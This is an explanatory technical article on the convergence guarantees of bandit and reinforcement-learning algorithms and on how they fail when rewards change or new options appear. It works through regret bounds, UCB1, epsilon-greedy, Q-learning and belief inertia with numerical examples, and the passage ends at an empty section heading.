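# Why reinforcement learners can miss the best option when options or rewards change

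## What does the guarantee promise, and what does it assume?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Nobody shows it the right answer. It acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its later choices to collect more. A well-known theoretical guarantee says that, under certain conditions, a learner that keeps trying every option in an unchanging environment will come to prefer the best one.

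In real environments, rewards often drift, or a new option appears after the learner has settled on an old one. The guarantee then no longer applies. The learner may detect the change too slowly, it may never try the option that is now best, or no option may stay best long enough for the learner to find it. To tell these failures apart, we need to know what the guarantee states and what it assumes.

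### The bandit problem

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. In each round, the learner picks one of a fixed number of options, K, and receives a random reward. Each option has its own reward probabilities, which the learner does not know, and a choice in one round does not affect the rewards the options give later. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. The machine in this problem has several arms, so bandit papers call the options arms. *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) instead uses the example of choosing among several treatments of unknown efficacy for a long sequence of patients.

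A bandit is stationary if its options and their reward probabilities never change. Even then, a learner can settle on a worse option after too few tries. Suppose two options give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0.6, and otherwise give 0. A learner tries each once and from then on always picks the option with the higher average reward. It has at least a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 chance of getting stuck on the worse option, because that is the probability that the worse option gives 1 on its first try and the better one gives 0. The better option's average then stays at 0 and the worse option's average stays above 0, so the learner never picks the better option again.

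The remedy is exploration: trying options that do not currently look best in order to learn about them. Exploration costs reward, and the usual measure of the cost is regret, the expected reward lost by comparison with always taking the single best option. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

R(n) = Σⱼ Δⱼ · E[Tⱼ(n)]

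Here Tⱼ(n) is the number of times the learner picks option j in the first n rounds, E[·] is the expected value, and Δⱼ is the gap between the best option's mean reward and option j's. Regret therefore counts the tries of worse options and weights each by what it costs. If regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round goes to zero, and in that sense the learner has found the best option. (A single yardstick makes sense only while one option stays best; for changing rewards there is a stricter measure, dynamic regret.)

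### Rules for exploring

In 1952, the statistician Herbert Robbins, who later co-wrote the 1985 paper, described a simple rule for choosing between two options. The learner picks the option with the higher average reward so far, except in a sparse set of rounds reserved in advance for forced trials. The forced trials never stop, so each option's observed average converges to its true mean. They also become rarer, so their share of all rounds goes to zero and the average reward per round approaches that of the better option. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Herbert Robbins* (2024), the rule became the prototype for a class of methods in control engineering. One drawback, which Lai and Robbins pointed out, is that the best spacing of the forced trials depends on reward probabilities that the learner does not know.

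The ε-greedy rule replaces the timetable with a coin. The learner keeps an average reward for each option. In each round it picks the option with the highest average with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it picks uniformly at random from all K options. If ε stays constant, each worse option gets at least a share ε/K of the rounds forever, and regret grows linearly. The obvious fix is to let ε fall. Auer and colleagues proved that regret grows only logarithmically if in round t

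ε = cK / (d²t), or 1 while that expression exceeds 1

where c is a constant (above 5 is enough) and d is a number no larger than the gap between the best option and the runner-up. So the designer has to know something about the gap beforehand. This turned out to matter in their simulations, which ran for 100,000 rounds and averaged over 100 runs. A well-tuned version of the rule beat its rivals almost everywhere, but its performance fell off quickly when the tuning was wrong.

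The upper confidence bound rule, in the version UCB1, needs no such knowledge. It takes rewards between 0 and 1 and begins by trying every option once. In each later round t it computes an index for every option and picks the option with the highest:

index = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / s)

where s is the number of times the learner has tried that option. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks with every try of the option and creeps upward, with the logarithm of t, while the option sits idle. An option that has looked bad will therefore get another try sooner or later, though the waits grow longer and longer.

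The size of the bonus comes from a standard inequality (Chernoff–Hoeffding). By that inequality, the chance that an average over s tries misses the true mean by more than the bonus, in a given direction, is at most 1/t⁴. Now take a worse option with gap Δ. After 8 ln n / Δ² tries its bonus is at most half the gap. From then on it can have the highest index only if its own average is too high, or the best option's average too low, by more than the respective bonus. Those events are so rare that their probabilities, added up over all rounds, come to a small constant. The result is a bound that holds after any number of rounds n, and not only in the limit:

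E[Tⱼ(n)] ≤ 8 ln n / Δⱼ² + 1 + π²/3

### How little exploring is enough

No sensible learner can do better than logarithmic regret. To make this precise, Lai and Robbins first had to say which learners count. A rule that always picks option 1 has zero regret whenever option 1 happens to be best, so they considered only learners whose regret grows more slowly than any power of n, however small, in every bandit of the family under study. For such learners, and under mild conditions on the reward distributions, the number of tries of a worse option j satisfies, as n goes to infinity,

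lim inf E[Tⱼ(n)] / ln n ≥ 1 / D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between option j's rewards and the best option's. It measures how much evidence an average observation of option j provides against the hypothesis that j pays as well as the best. If the options pay 1 with probability p (the worse one) and q (the best one), and otherwise 0, then

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For the two options from before, with success rates 0.5 and 0.6, D is about 0.0204. Over one million rounds, ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8, so the bound requires roughly 680 tries of the worse option. The bound holds in the limit, so at a million rounds this figure is a guide and not a strict minimum. After 680 tries, the accumulated evidence typically favors a success rate of 0.5 over 0.6 for that option by a factor of about a million. With much less evidence, the learner would be more likely to misjudge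 the option, and that mistake can reduce its expected reward in nearly every one of the million rounds.

The UCB1 bound for the same case is 8 × 13.8 / 0.01, or about 11,000 tries. The table compares both with some cruder ways of choosing.

| Learner, over one million rounds | Tries of the worse option | Successes lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lai–Robbins lower bound | about 680 | about 68 |
| ε-greedy, falling ε (c = 6, d = 0.1), random picks alone | about 4,600 | about 460 |
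| UCB1, upper bound | about 11,000 | about 1,100 |
| ε-greedy, ε fixed at 0.1, random picks alone | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Purely random choice | 500,000 | 50,000 |

The UCB1 figure is a loose upper bound. If both averages exactly equaled their true values, the two indices would be equal after about 2,500 tries of the worse option. Auer and colleagues also give a more complicated rule, UCB2. The part of its bound that grows with ln n can be made arbitrarily close to ln n / (2Δ²), about 690 tries here, but this makes the constant term larger.

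A loss of 68, or even 1,100, is small compared with some 600,000 successes. In a stationary bandit, the learner keeps its loss this low by rarely trying the option that looks worse, and by trying it less often as time goes on. At the Lai–Robbins rate, only about 34 of its 680 tries of that option fall in the last 500,000 rounds.

### Choices that lead to new situations

A Markov decision process (MDP) extends the bandit to problems where actions also affect the learner's next state. The set of states is finite. In each state the learner takes an action, receives a random reward and moves to a next state. The probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions. Since an action can affect rewards much later, the learner tries to maximize the total of future rewards, usually discounted so that a reward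 k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, for some γ between 0 and 1.

Q-learning is the classic method for this setting. The learner keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, its estimate of the discounted reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. When it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it changes that one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · (highest Q-value in s′)]

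The number α is the step size. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that every entry converges to its true optimal value with probability 1. They assumed that rewards are bounded, that the values are stored in a lookup table, that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely many times, and that the step sizes for each state-action pair sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum.

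The step sizes must shrink, but not too quickly. They must sum to infinity so that an estimate can move any distance from a bad starting value, and their squares must have a finite sum so that random noise in the rewards eventually averages out. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meets both conditions. A constant step of 0.1 fails the second, so the estimates keep fluctuating forever. The sequence 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on fails the first, because its sum is too small to correct a starting value that is far enough off.

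To prove that the learner's Q-values converge to the optimal values, Watkins and Dayan imagine writing each experience on a card (state, action, next state, reward, step size) and adding it to a deck. From the deck they construct an artificial decision process that replays old cards at random, with probabilities that depend on the step sizes. The learner's Q-values are exactly the optimal values for this replay process. As the deck grows, the replay process becomes more like the real one, so the Q-values approach the real optimal values. This works only if the oldest cards describe the same environment as the newest.

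Watkins and Dayan concede that the condition of trying everything infinitely often may seem strong, but they say no method could be certain of finding an optimal policy under a weaker one.

The theorem concerns the table and not the behavior. A learner that picks actions at random forever satisfies every condition, ends up with a perfect table, and never makes use of it. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, closed this gap with a condition on the way the learner chooses, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. It has two parts:

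- in every state that the learner visits infinitely often, it takes every action infinitely often;
- in the limit, it takes the action with the highest Q-value with probability 1.

Under GLIE, Q-learning's table converges to the optimal values and its actions converge to an optimal policy. The same holds for SARSA(0), which updates toward the estimated value of the action the learner takes next instead of the action with the highest estimate. The ε-greedy rule satisfies GLIE if ε in state s equals c/n(s), where n(s) counts the visits to s and c lies between 0 and 1. The probabilities 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so the random tries never end. With 1/n(s)², there would almost surely be only finitely many random tries.

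Exploration that never ends can still be very rare, though. With c just under 1, this schedule produces fewer than 15 random choices in the first million visits to a state. If the state has two actions, about seven of those choices go to the one that looks worse, and seven tries are too few to distinguish a success rate of 0.5 from one of 0.6. A learner that is guaranteed to converge in the limit can therefore still be wrong for any practical length of time.

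Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that a learner adapts more slowly as it explores less. A learner that explores at a constant rate stays adaptive, but it never acts quite optimally and can even learn to favor different actions. In their three-state example, the best action in one state changes once the learner makes half its moves at random, because the otherwise better route passes a point where a random mistake brings a large penalty. If a learner with a constant exploration rate still uses shrinking step sizes, as their convergence proof requires, it keeps exploring forever but eventually learns almost nothing from what it finds.

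### Exploration that nobody programmed

Unlike all the rules so far, the stochastic gradient bandit doesn't add exploration on purpose. It is the simplest member of the policy-gradient family, which is also used to fine-tune large language models. It keeps a number θ(a) for each option a and picks a with probability π(a) proportional to the exponential of θ(a). After picking a and receiving reward R, it adds η(1 − π(a))R to θ(a) and subtracts ηπ(b)R from θ(b) for every other option b. The learning rate η is its only setting.

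Older proofs that this rule finds the best option needed a tiny or shrinking learning rate. In *Small steps no more*, Mei and colleagues (2025) proved that, for any constant learning rate η, the probability of picking the best option goes to 1 with probability 1. They assume that rewards are bounded and that no two options have the same mean reward. The main step of the proof shows that the rule keeps trying at least two options forever. As π(a) approaches 1, the factor 1 − π(a) shrinks the updates that push it higher, so the chance of picking another option falls no faster than 1/t, and these chances sum to infinity. On average, the updates favor the better of the options that are tried infinitely often, and a further argument by contradiction shows that the best option is among them. Some faster policy-gradient methods don't slow their updates in this way, and they have a positive probability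 of committing to a worse option forever.

Convergence can take a long time here too. In a test with four options, Mei and colleagues ran the rule ten times for a million steps at each of several learning rates. At rates of 1 and 10, every run quickly approached the optimum. At a rate of 100, one of the ten runs was still far from it after a million steps, and at 1,000, three were. The proof covers only bandits and does not directly extend to MDPs.

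### Stability alone is not enough

Even in an unchanging environment, a competent learner may never find the best option, and the clearest example is an optimal learner.

In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild considered a seller who can charge one of a finite number of prices, does not know how demand depends on price, and discounts future profit. He found that, in general, a seller who experiments optimally is not certain to learn the truth. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) established incomplete learning for a general class of discounted bandit problems. The optimal strategy in these problems is to compute a number called the Gittins index for each option, using only the evidence about that option, and pick the option with the highest index.

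Suppose option A is known to give a reward of 1 half the time. Option B gives a reward of 1 with probability either 0.6 (good) or 0.3 (bad), and the learner at first considers both equally likely. It discounts future rewards with γ = 0.9. Let p be its current probability that B is good. Trying B once gives an expected 0.2 − 0.3p less reward than A. Even if that one try revealed whether B is good, the later gain would be worth at most 0.1 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9 if B is good and nothing if it is bad, so at most 0.9p in expectation. Trying B can therefore be worthwhile only if p is at least 1/6.

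An optimal learner starts by trying B in this case. But each failure multiplies the odds that B is good by 0.4/0.7, and three failures in a row lower p to about 0.157, below the threshold. The learner then goes back to A. Since A provides no information about B, p stays the same and the learner keeps choosing A. If B is the better option, the first three tries all fail 6.4% of the time, so at least that share of optimal learners abandon it forever. With γ = 0.999 the threshold falls to about 1 in 500, but it stays above zero for any γ below 1.

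None of this contradicts the theorems about Q-learning. In those theorems, discounting only helps define the values that the table should contain, and the designer makes the learner explore. Rothschild's seller weighs the cost of exploring and decides how much to do. It stops exploring because that is the right decision given what it knows, but it occasionally settles on the wrong option.

The other exception is a learning method, Monte Carlo Exploring Starts, which does not always converge to the optimum. Whether it did had been an open question for decades until *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026) gave counterexamples. The method looks at least as safe as Q-learning because it starts each episode from a randomly drawn state and action, and every pair keeps some minimum chance of being drawn. From there it follows the policy that currently seems best. It then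 averages the rewards that followed, either for the starting pair only ("initial-visit") or for every pair it met on the way ("first-visit").

The example for the initial-visit version has three states. In each, "move" earns a reward of 1 and "stay" earns 0, so moving is always better. A scheme that depends on the learner's current estimates chooses most of the starting pairs, and the rest are uniformly random. From one set of initial estimates, 99.6% of runs converged to a point where both actions look equally good in every state, at a value of about 1.6, while always moving has a value of about 5.3. This happens because each estimate is a plain average, whose step size is one over the number of updates, so the estimate for the action with fewer updates moves in larger steps. While the learner cycles among bad policies, the scheme gives "move" more updates than "stay". When the learner then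 reaches the right policy by chance, the estimate for "stay" catches up in large steps, and the learner leaves that policy again.

For the first-visit version, they found a 13-state example. Part of the evidence is an analysis with the noise removed, in which the process settles on a wrong answer. The rest is 40,000 simulated runs of a billion steps each. The share of runs that escaped the trap fell from roughly 19% to about 0.01% as the learner's starting experience increased. Every run they continued to a trillion steps stayed stuck.

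The schemes for choosing starting pairs are contrived, so these examples are better evidence of what can be proved than of what usually happens. They do show that infinitely many tries and properly shrinking steps are not enough for every method. Q-learning avoids this problem because its updates use the highest estimated value among the next actions, whatever the learner does next. Monte Carlo averages include results from policies the learner has since abandoned, so the quantity being estimated changes even though the environment does not. Oliviers and Vinnicombe proved that the initial-visit version of Monte Carlo converges if each update divides a common, suitably shrinking step size by the current probability of starting with that action in that state. This evens out the updates across actions.

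### The assumptions

The theorems differ in detail, but the guarantee in its general form rests on five assumptions.

1. Fixed options. The set of options, and in an MDP the set of states, is the same from the first round to the last. "Trying everything infinitely often" refers to this set and no other.
2. Fixed rewards. Each option's reward probabilities stay the same, and in an MDP so do the probabilities of the next state. Old observations therefore remain valid evidence about the present.
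3. Endless exploration. No option ever gets its last try. The tries may become very rare, and for low regret they have to.
4. Suitable step sizes. For Q-learning with a lookup table they sum to infinity while their squares do not. The gradient bandit tolerates any constant rate, and Monte Carlo Exploring Starts needs steps that also balance the updates across actions.
5. Recoverable mistakes. The learner can get from every state to every other, so no single try can cut it off from the best option for good. Bandits satisfy this automatically, because there a choice never affects later rounds.

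## Why can one change in rewards defeat a learner that was right?

Suppose option 1 always gives a reward of 0.5 and option 2 at first gives 0. A learner tries both, learns that option 1 is better, and mostly picks it. Then option 2 starts to give a reward of 1. The learner was right to prefer option 1 before the change, and option 1 still gives the same reward. But the learner may need as much time to switch to option 2 as had passed before the change, and some learners need thousands of times as long.

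A learner that was right can miss a change in rewards for two reasons. The first is infrequent sampling. A good learner rarely tries an option that has done badly, so it may not find out that the option has improved. The second is that when the learner does try the option again, it averages the new rewards with all the old ones, and the many old rewards keep the estimate low. A recent name for this second problem is belief inertia.

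To count the loss we need a different yardstick from before. Jones, Brennan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Stationary Means*, give the example of a music service. Party music is the right recommendation in summer and holiday music in winter, so comparing the service with the best single song for the whole year makes little sense. Dynamic regret compares the learner with whichever option is best in each round:

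dynamic regret = Σₜ (μₜ* − E[μₜ(aₜ)])

Here μₜ* is the highest mean reward of any option in round t, and μₜ(aₜ) is the mean reward of the option the learner picks. A change point is a round whose reward probabilities differ from those of the round before. The example has one change point, after which each pick of option 1 earns 0.5 less on average than a pick of the best option.

### Infrequent sampling

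When option 1 gives a reward of 0.5 and option 2 gives 0, UCB1 tries option 2 only when that option's uncertainty bonus exceeds 0.5 plus the much smaller bonus of option 1. After a million rounds, UCB1 has tried option 2 about 108 times, and the next try can be almost 120,000 rounds away. If option 2's reward rises to 1 just after a try, UCB1 loses 0.5 in each of those rounds, or about 60,000 in total. It can't detect the change sooner, because the rewards from option 1 carry no information about option 2.

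UCB1's whole loss comes from the delay before it first tries option 2 after the change, because one try is enough to make it switch. The reward of 1 raises option 2's average by about 0.009, while the extra try lowers its bonus by only about 0.002. Option 2 then has the higher index, and the next try raises that index further, so UCB1 keeps choosing it.

Trying option 2 more often would shorten the wait, but the learner loses reward on each try while this option is bad. A rough calculation shows how the two losses are connected. Suppose the learner tries this option N times over T rounds without any change, losing Δ each time. Its total loss is ΔN, and the average gap between tries is T/N rounds. If the option then improves during one of those gaps and becomes better than the old favorite by δ, the learner loses about δT/N. The product of the two losses is δΔT, which does not depend on N,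 so a learner that halves its loss when nothing changes doubles what it can lose after a change.

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, turned this into a theorem about every possible learner. They start from a stationary bandit in which some option is clearly worse than the best one. They divide the run into equal blocks and choose one block at random. In that block the poor option becomes the best, and afterwards it returns to normal, so there are two change points. Then

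regret with the changes ≥ C · T / (regret without them)

where C depends on the reward distributions but not on T. It is larger when the learner has more to lose, and smaller when a few tries suffice to tell the improved option from the old one. The theorem requires the expected number of tries of the poor option to lie between a constant and a fixed share of T.

UCB's regret without changes grows like ln T, so its regret with changes must grow at least like T / ln T. Garivier and Moulines also conclude that no learner can keep both regrets below the order of √T. If T is a million rounds and constants are ignored, ln T is about 14, T / ln T is about 72,000 and √T is 1,000. Protecting a learner against one temporary improvement therefore raises its regret without changes from the order of 14 to the order of 1,000.

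Jones and colleagues go through a textbook version of the same result, whose proof shows why a cleverer learner doesn't help. Two options have mean rewards that differ by Δ, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Suppose a learner has sublinear regret R when nothing changes. Then, for a long enough run of T steps, there is a bandit with at most two change points on which the learner's regret is at least T / (22R). The mean rewards in that bandit always differ by at least Δ.

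The idea is to put the change where the learner looks least:

1. Cut the run into L equal blocks. If the learner expects to try the worse option N times in total, then in at least one block it expects to try it no more than N/L times.
2. Raise that option's mean by √(2L/N) during this block only. Each try then provides L/N units of evidence that something has changed (the units are those of the Kullback–Leibler divergence), so the whole block provides at most one unit.
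3. One unit is too little to be sure. In a long block, the learner has a chance of nearly 1/(2e), or about 18%, of spending at least half of it on the option that is no longer best.
4. Choose L so that the increase is at least 2Δ. The improved option then leads by at least Δ, and each round spent on the other one costs that much.

The learner may use any rule it likes for interpreting its observations. It has too few of them.

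This problem would disappear if the learner could also see the rewards of the options it didn't pick. *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2016) compares the bandit problem with this "full-information" version. If both the number of changes and the total variance of the rewards stay below a fixed limit, a learner with full information can keep its regret below a constant, however long the run, but in the bandit problem the lower bound on regret still grows with T.

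### Belief inertia

An ε-greedy learner with a constant ε still does badly on our example, although infrequent sampling is not its main problem, since it keeps making random picks at the same rate.

A learner with ε = 0.1 chooses between two options for 10,000 rounds, and the rewards change after round 5,000. Half of its random picks go to option 2, so it tries that option in 5% of rounds. Before the change, it tries option 2 about 250 times and receives 0 every time. After the change, each try gives a reward of 1. But the learner compares averages, and option 2's average reaches 0.5 only when it has given as many ones as zeros. That takes about 250 more tries, which need about 5,000 rounds, all that remain.

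The learner sees the first reward of 1 after about 20 rounds. Halfway through the remaining time, it has seen about 125 of them in a row from an option that had never given a reward before. It still picks option 1 whenever it isn't exploring. In total, it misses about 2,400 of the 7,500 in reward it could have collected.

More exploration doesn't help. With ε = 0.2, the learner collects ones twice as fast after the change, but it also collected twice as many zeros before it, and the wait is again 5,000 rounds. In general, suppose the learner has tried an option n times with an average of a, the option now pays b, and the favorite pays c, which is between a and b. To draw level it needs

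n · (c − a) / (b − c)

more tries. In the example, this is n. If option 2 had improved only to 0.6, it would be 0.5/0.1 = 5 times n, and the learner would need five times as long as it had spent before the change.

The same thing happens when the favorite gets worse, although the learner then sees the bad rewards immediately. Suppose option 1 gives a reward of 1 and option 2 gives 0.5 for the first 5,000 rounds, after which option 1 drops to 0. By then the learner has received about 4,750 ones from option 1. It needs as many zeros to bring that option's average down to 0.5, and it picks option 1 in 95% of rounds, so this also takes about 5,000 rounds.

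Jones and colleagues show a similar run with UCB. In the first half only one option gave rewards, and in the second half only the other did. UCB quickly raised its estimate of the option that had begun to give rewards, but it didn't make a matching correction to its estimate of the one that had stopped. By the end it had divided its picks about equally between the two.

Infrequent sampling and belief inertia can also combine. The table shows results for the same change in rewards, from (0.5, 0) to (0.5, 1), but now the change happens after a million rounds. The falling-ε rule uses the same settings as in the earlier table, c = 6 and d = 0.1.

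| Learner | Tries of option 2 before the change | Further rounds until it prefers option 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UCB1 | about 108 | up to about 120,000 |
| ε-greedy, ε fixed at 0.1 | about 50,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| ε-greedy, falling ε | about 4,600 | about 2.3 billion |

The falling-ε rule has logarithmic regret in a stationary bandit, but here it does far worse than the cruder rule with a fixed ε. It collected 4,600 zeros from option 2, most of them early, when it still explored a lot, and it needs 4,600 ones to balance them. It now tries option 2 about once in 1,700 rounds, and that rate keeps falling.

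### The worst single change

A learner's worst-case regret is its largest expected loss over a class of bandits, here those with rewards between 0 and 1 and at most one change point. Theorems from November 2025 show that for three standard learners this regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, so the average loss per round doesn't go to zero. Each proof constructs a bandit with deterministic rewards, tailored to the learner's rule.

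An explore-then-commit learner tries each of the K options m times, then chooses the one with the highest average reward in every remaining round. Its worst-case regret over T rounds is at least (1 − 1/K)T. Suppose option 1 gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0 while the learner explores. The learner then commits to option 1, but at that moment option 1 drops to 0 and option 2 rises to 1. The learner loses 1 in every round except the m early tries of option 1, so it loses T − m in total. Exploration takes Km of the T rounds, so m is at most T/K, which gives the bound.

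With two options, 10,000 rounds and 100 tries of each option, the loss is 9,900 out of 10,000. A longer exploration phase reduces the loss only because the learner spends more of the run choosing without regard to the rewards.

**ε-greedy.** Here the worst-case regret is at least T/8 for every constant ε. The proof needs two bandits. For ε above 4K/T it uses the example from before, with any additional options paying 0 throughout and the change at the halfway point. The loss is at least

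¼ · (T − √(KT/ε))

The bound includes the square root because the number of random tries varies by chance from run to run, and some learners catch up before the end. For two options, ε = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 2,390. At ε = 4K/T, the square root equals T/2 and the bound is exactly T/8.

When ε is smaller than that, the expected number of random tries of any given option is less than four over the entire run. The learner then has little old evidence to overcome, but it can miss an early improvement for so long that its loss is at least T/5. No value of ε therefore avoids both this infrequent sampling and the belief inertia that affects larger values.

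An upper-confidence (UCB) learner is harder to trap because it tracks how uncertain each average is. The theorem first covers a version that is given the run length T and gives an option tried s times a bonus of √(2 ln T / s). It then extends the bound to UCB1.

Suppose a learner chooses between two options for 1,000 rounds. For the first 190 rounds, both options give a reward of 0. Their averages are equal, so the learner always picks the option it has tried less, and by round 190 it has tried each one 95 times. The two indices are then tied at about 0.381. From round 191 on, option 1 gives a reward of 0.38 and option 2 gives a reward of 1.

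The learner breaks the tie at random. If it picks option 2, it receives 1 and keeps picking it. If it picks option 1, the reward of 0.38 raises that option's average from 0 to about 0.004, and the extra try lowers its bonus by about 0.002. Option 1 now has the higher index, so the learner picks it again. The average keeps rising enough to offset the shrinking bonus, so option 1's index never falls back to option 2's 0.381. The learner picks option 1 for the remaining 810 rounds and loses 0.62 each time, about 500 in total. This happens in half the runs, so the expected loss is about 250.

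Collecting the old zeros used up most of option 2's bonus, so a mediocre reward from option 1 is enough to keep the learner away, and it never sees a good reward from option 2. This differs from the ε-greedy case, where the old zeros outweighed good rewards that the learner did see.

The general construction lets the learner try each of K options c times at a reward of 0. Then one option rises to 1 and all the others to √(2 ln T / c). The expected loss is at least

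(1 − 1/K) · (T − Kc) · (1 − √(2 ln T / c))

A small c leaves more rounds in which to lose, but the other options then have to pay more to hold the learner, which makes each of those rounds less costly. With a suitable c, the theorem puts the worst-case regret above 0.07(1 − 1/K)T whenever T exceeds 4K ln T. (The published proof loses a factor of 4 in its last step, and the argument as written needs T to be above roughly 5K ln T. With two options, a few dozen rounds meet either condition.)

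The figure of 0.07 applies to the shortest runs, and the fraction rises toward 1 − 1/K in longer ones. With two options and a million rounds, if the change comes after 24,000 rounds and the lesser option rises to 0.048, the expected loss is about 465,000. In a stationary bandit with rewards of 1 and 0.048, the UCB1 bound from Auer and colleagues limits the loss to about 120.

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

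Whoever constructs these bandits knows the learner's rule and chooses the size and timing of the change to make that rule fail. Small alterations can make a large difference. If option 1 in the 1,000-round example rose to 0.1 instead of 0.38, its index would drop below option 2's after one try. The learner would then pick option 2 in the next round and stay with it.

For ε-greedy, the timing matters most. If option 2 improves after 1,000 rounds instead of 5,000, the learner has recorded only about 50 zeros for it, and its average catches up with the other option's around round 2,000. By then the learner has lost about 500 in reward, but it has 8,000 rounds left to benefit.

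In a 10,000-round simulation by Garivier and Moulines, one of three options improves and later gets worse again. The options give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, except that the third option's probability is 0.9 between rounds 3,000 and 5,000. UCB1 reacted very quickly to the improvement because the third option had been nearly as good as the best, so UCB1 was still trying it fairly often and was still unsure about it.

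When the third option fell back to 0.4, UCB1 took very long to return to the first. Before the drop, it had picked the third option in most of 2,000 rounds, with an average reward near 0.9. By the formula above, which also works for falling averages, it takes 8,000 tries at 0.4 to bring an average of 0.9 over 2,000 tries down to 0.5, and only 5,000 rounds remained. The bonus for the rarely picked first option shortens the delay somewhat.

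So after a single change, a standard learner may lose almost no time or most of the run. Long delays can occur without a contrived bandit, as in this simulation's second change, where an option that has been good for a long time simply stops being good.

### What survives the change

The convergence theorems for stationary environments still apply if the rewards change a finite number of times, because the environment is stationary after the last change. The learner enters this final stretch with misleading estimates, but theorems like the one for Q-learning hold for any starting estimates. They only require that the learner still tries everything infinitely often and that its remaining step sizes sum to infinity. If both conditions hold for the whole run, they also hold for the rounds that remain after any finite number have passed.

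We can follow this in the estimate itself. After further updates with step sizes α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on, the old estimate still counts with a weight of

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃) …

For step sizes below 1, this product goes to zero exactly when the step sizes sum to infinity. A plain average over n old and y new observations gives the old ones a weight of n/(n + y). This weight also goes to zero as y grows, but it does not fall to one half until y equals n.

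Explore-then-commit fails the requirement because it stops trying the other options. The optimal discounting learner described earlier also fails it, because it stops trying option B after a few failures and would not detect any later improvement in B.

UCB1 recovers from any single change, yet its worst-case regret is proportional to T, the number of rounds. Both results hold because they treat T differently. For convergence, we fix the bandit, including the round when it changes, and let the run continue for as long as necessary. For worst-case regret, we fix the length of the run first and then look for the most harmful bandit, so a longer run allows a later change. If the 1,000-round example continued under UCB1, the learner would try option 2 again at about round 6,000 and stay with it. By then it would have lost about 3,600, which is negligible in a run of a billion rounds. But in a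 run that long, the change could also have come much later and done proportionally more damage.

After the change, there is no useful limit on how long the learner can take to recover. For ε-greedy with a constant ε, the delay is proportional to the time before the change, which can be any length. Discarding old evidence or restarting the learner would limit the delay, but the learner would perform worse in periods when nothing changes.

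Under the slowest exploration schedules that the theorems allow, a learner will eventually try a neglected action with probability 1, but the expected wait is infinite. GLIE, the condition from Singh and colleagues, lets a learner explore with probability c/n on its nth visit to a state, with c just under 1. If there are two actions, the learner tries the worse-looking one on visit n with a probability of about 1/(2n), and the chance that it never does so between visit n and visit kn is about 1/√k. If the neglected action becomes the best one after a million visits, there is about an even chance that the learner still hasn't tried it again by visit four million.

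## What happens when new options are added?

When an old option improves, the learner's old evidence still lowers the option's estimated value. A new option has no old evidence, so belief inertia cannot make the learner miss it. But the learner may never try the new option, or, if new options keep arriving, it may spend so many rounds trying them that few are left for the best one.

### A single late arrival

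Suppose a learner has chosen among nine options for a million rounds when a tenth becomes available. The tenth always gives a reward of 1, and the others give less.

UCB1 tries a new option in the next round because an untried option has an infinite uncertainty bonus. The ε-greedy rule has no such bonus, so if the designer starts a new option's average at 0, the learner can reach that option only through a random pick.

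Let ε fall as 1/t, which is still slow enough to keep the random picks going forever. With ten options, the learner tries the new one in round t with probability 1/(10t). Between its arrival and round n, the expected number of tries is

(1/10) · ln(n / 1,000,000)

The expected number of times the learner has tried the option is about 0.23 by round ten million and doesn't reach 1 until about round 22 billion. The chance that the learner has never tried it is 79% at round ten million and still 37% at round 22 billion.

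| Learner, with ten options | First try of an option that arrives after a million rounds |
| --- | --- |
| UCB1 | at once |
| ε-greedy, ε fixed at 0.1 | after about 100 rounds on average |
| ε-greedy, falling ε (c = 6, d = 0.1) | after about 1,700 rounds on average |
| ε-greedy, ε = 1/t | even odds by about round one billion |
| Explore-then-commit | never |

Once the ε-greedy learner tries the new option, a single reward of 1 makes it the favorite. But if the option succeeds only 90% of the time, the first try fails 10% of the time. After a failure, the option's average stays at 0, and under the 1/t schedule the round number must grow another thousandfold before the learner has a 50% chance of having tried the option again.

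The designer could instead start every new option's average at 1, so that the learner tries it immediately. But one failure removes this advantage, and an option with a success rate of 0.6 fails on its first try 40% of the time. UCB1 is more likely to try the option again after a failure because its bonus shrinks gradually.

That persistence loses successes when the new option is worse. Suppose UCB1 mostly picks an option with a success rate of 0.6, and an option with a rate of 0.5 arrives after a million rounds. UCB1 picks the new option about 2,500 times in a row before it returns to the old one, and loses about 250 successes. Even a new option that never succeeds gets about 75 tries. The loss is small for one arrival in a million rounds, but if an option with a rate of 0.5 arrived every 2,500 rounds, UCB1 would hardly ever pick the option with a rate of 0.6.

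### A new option in every round

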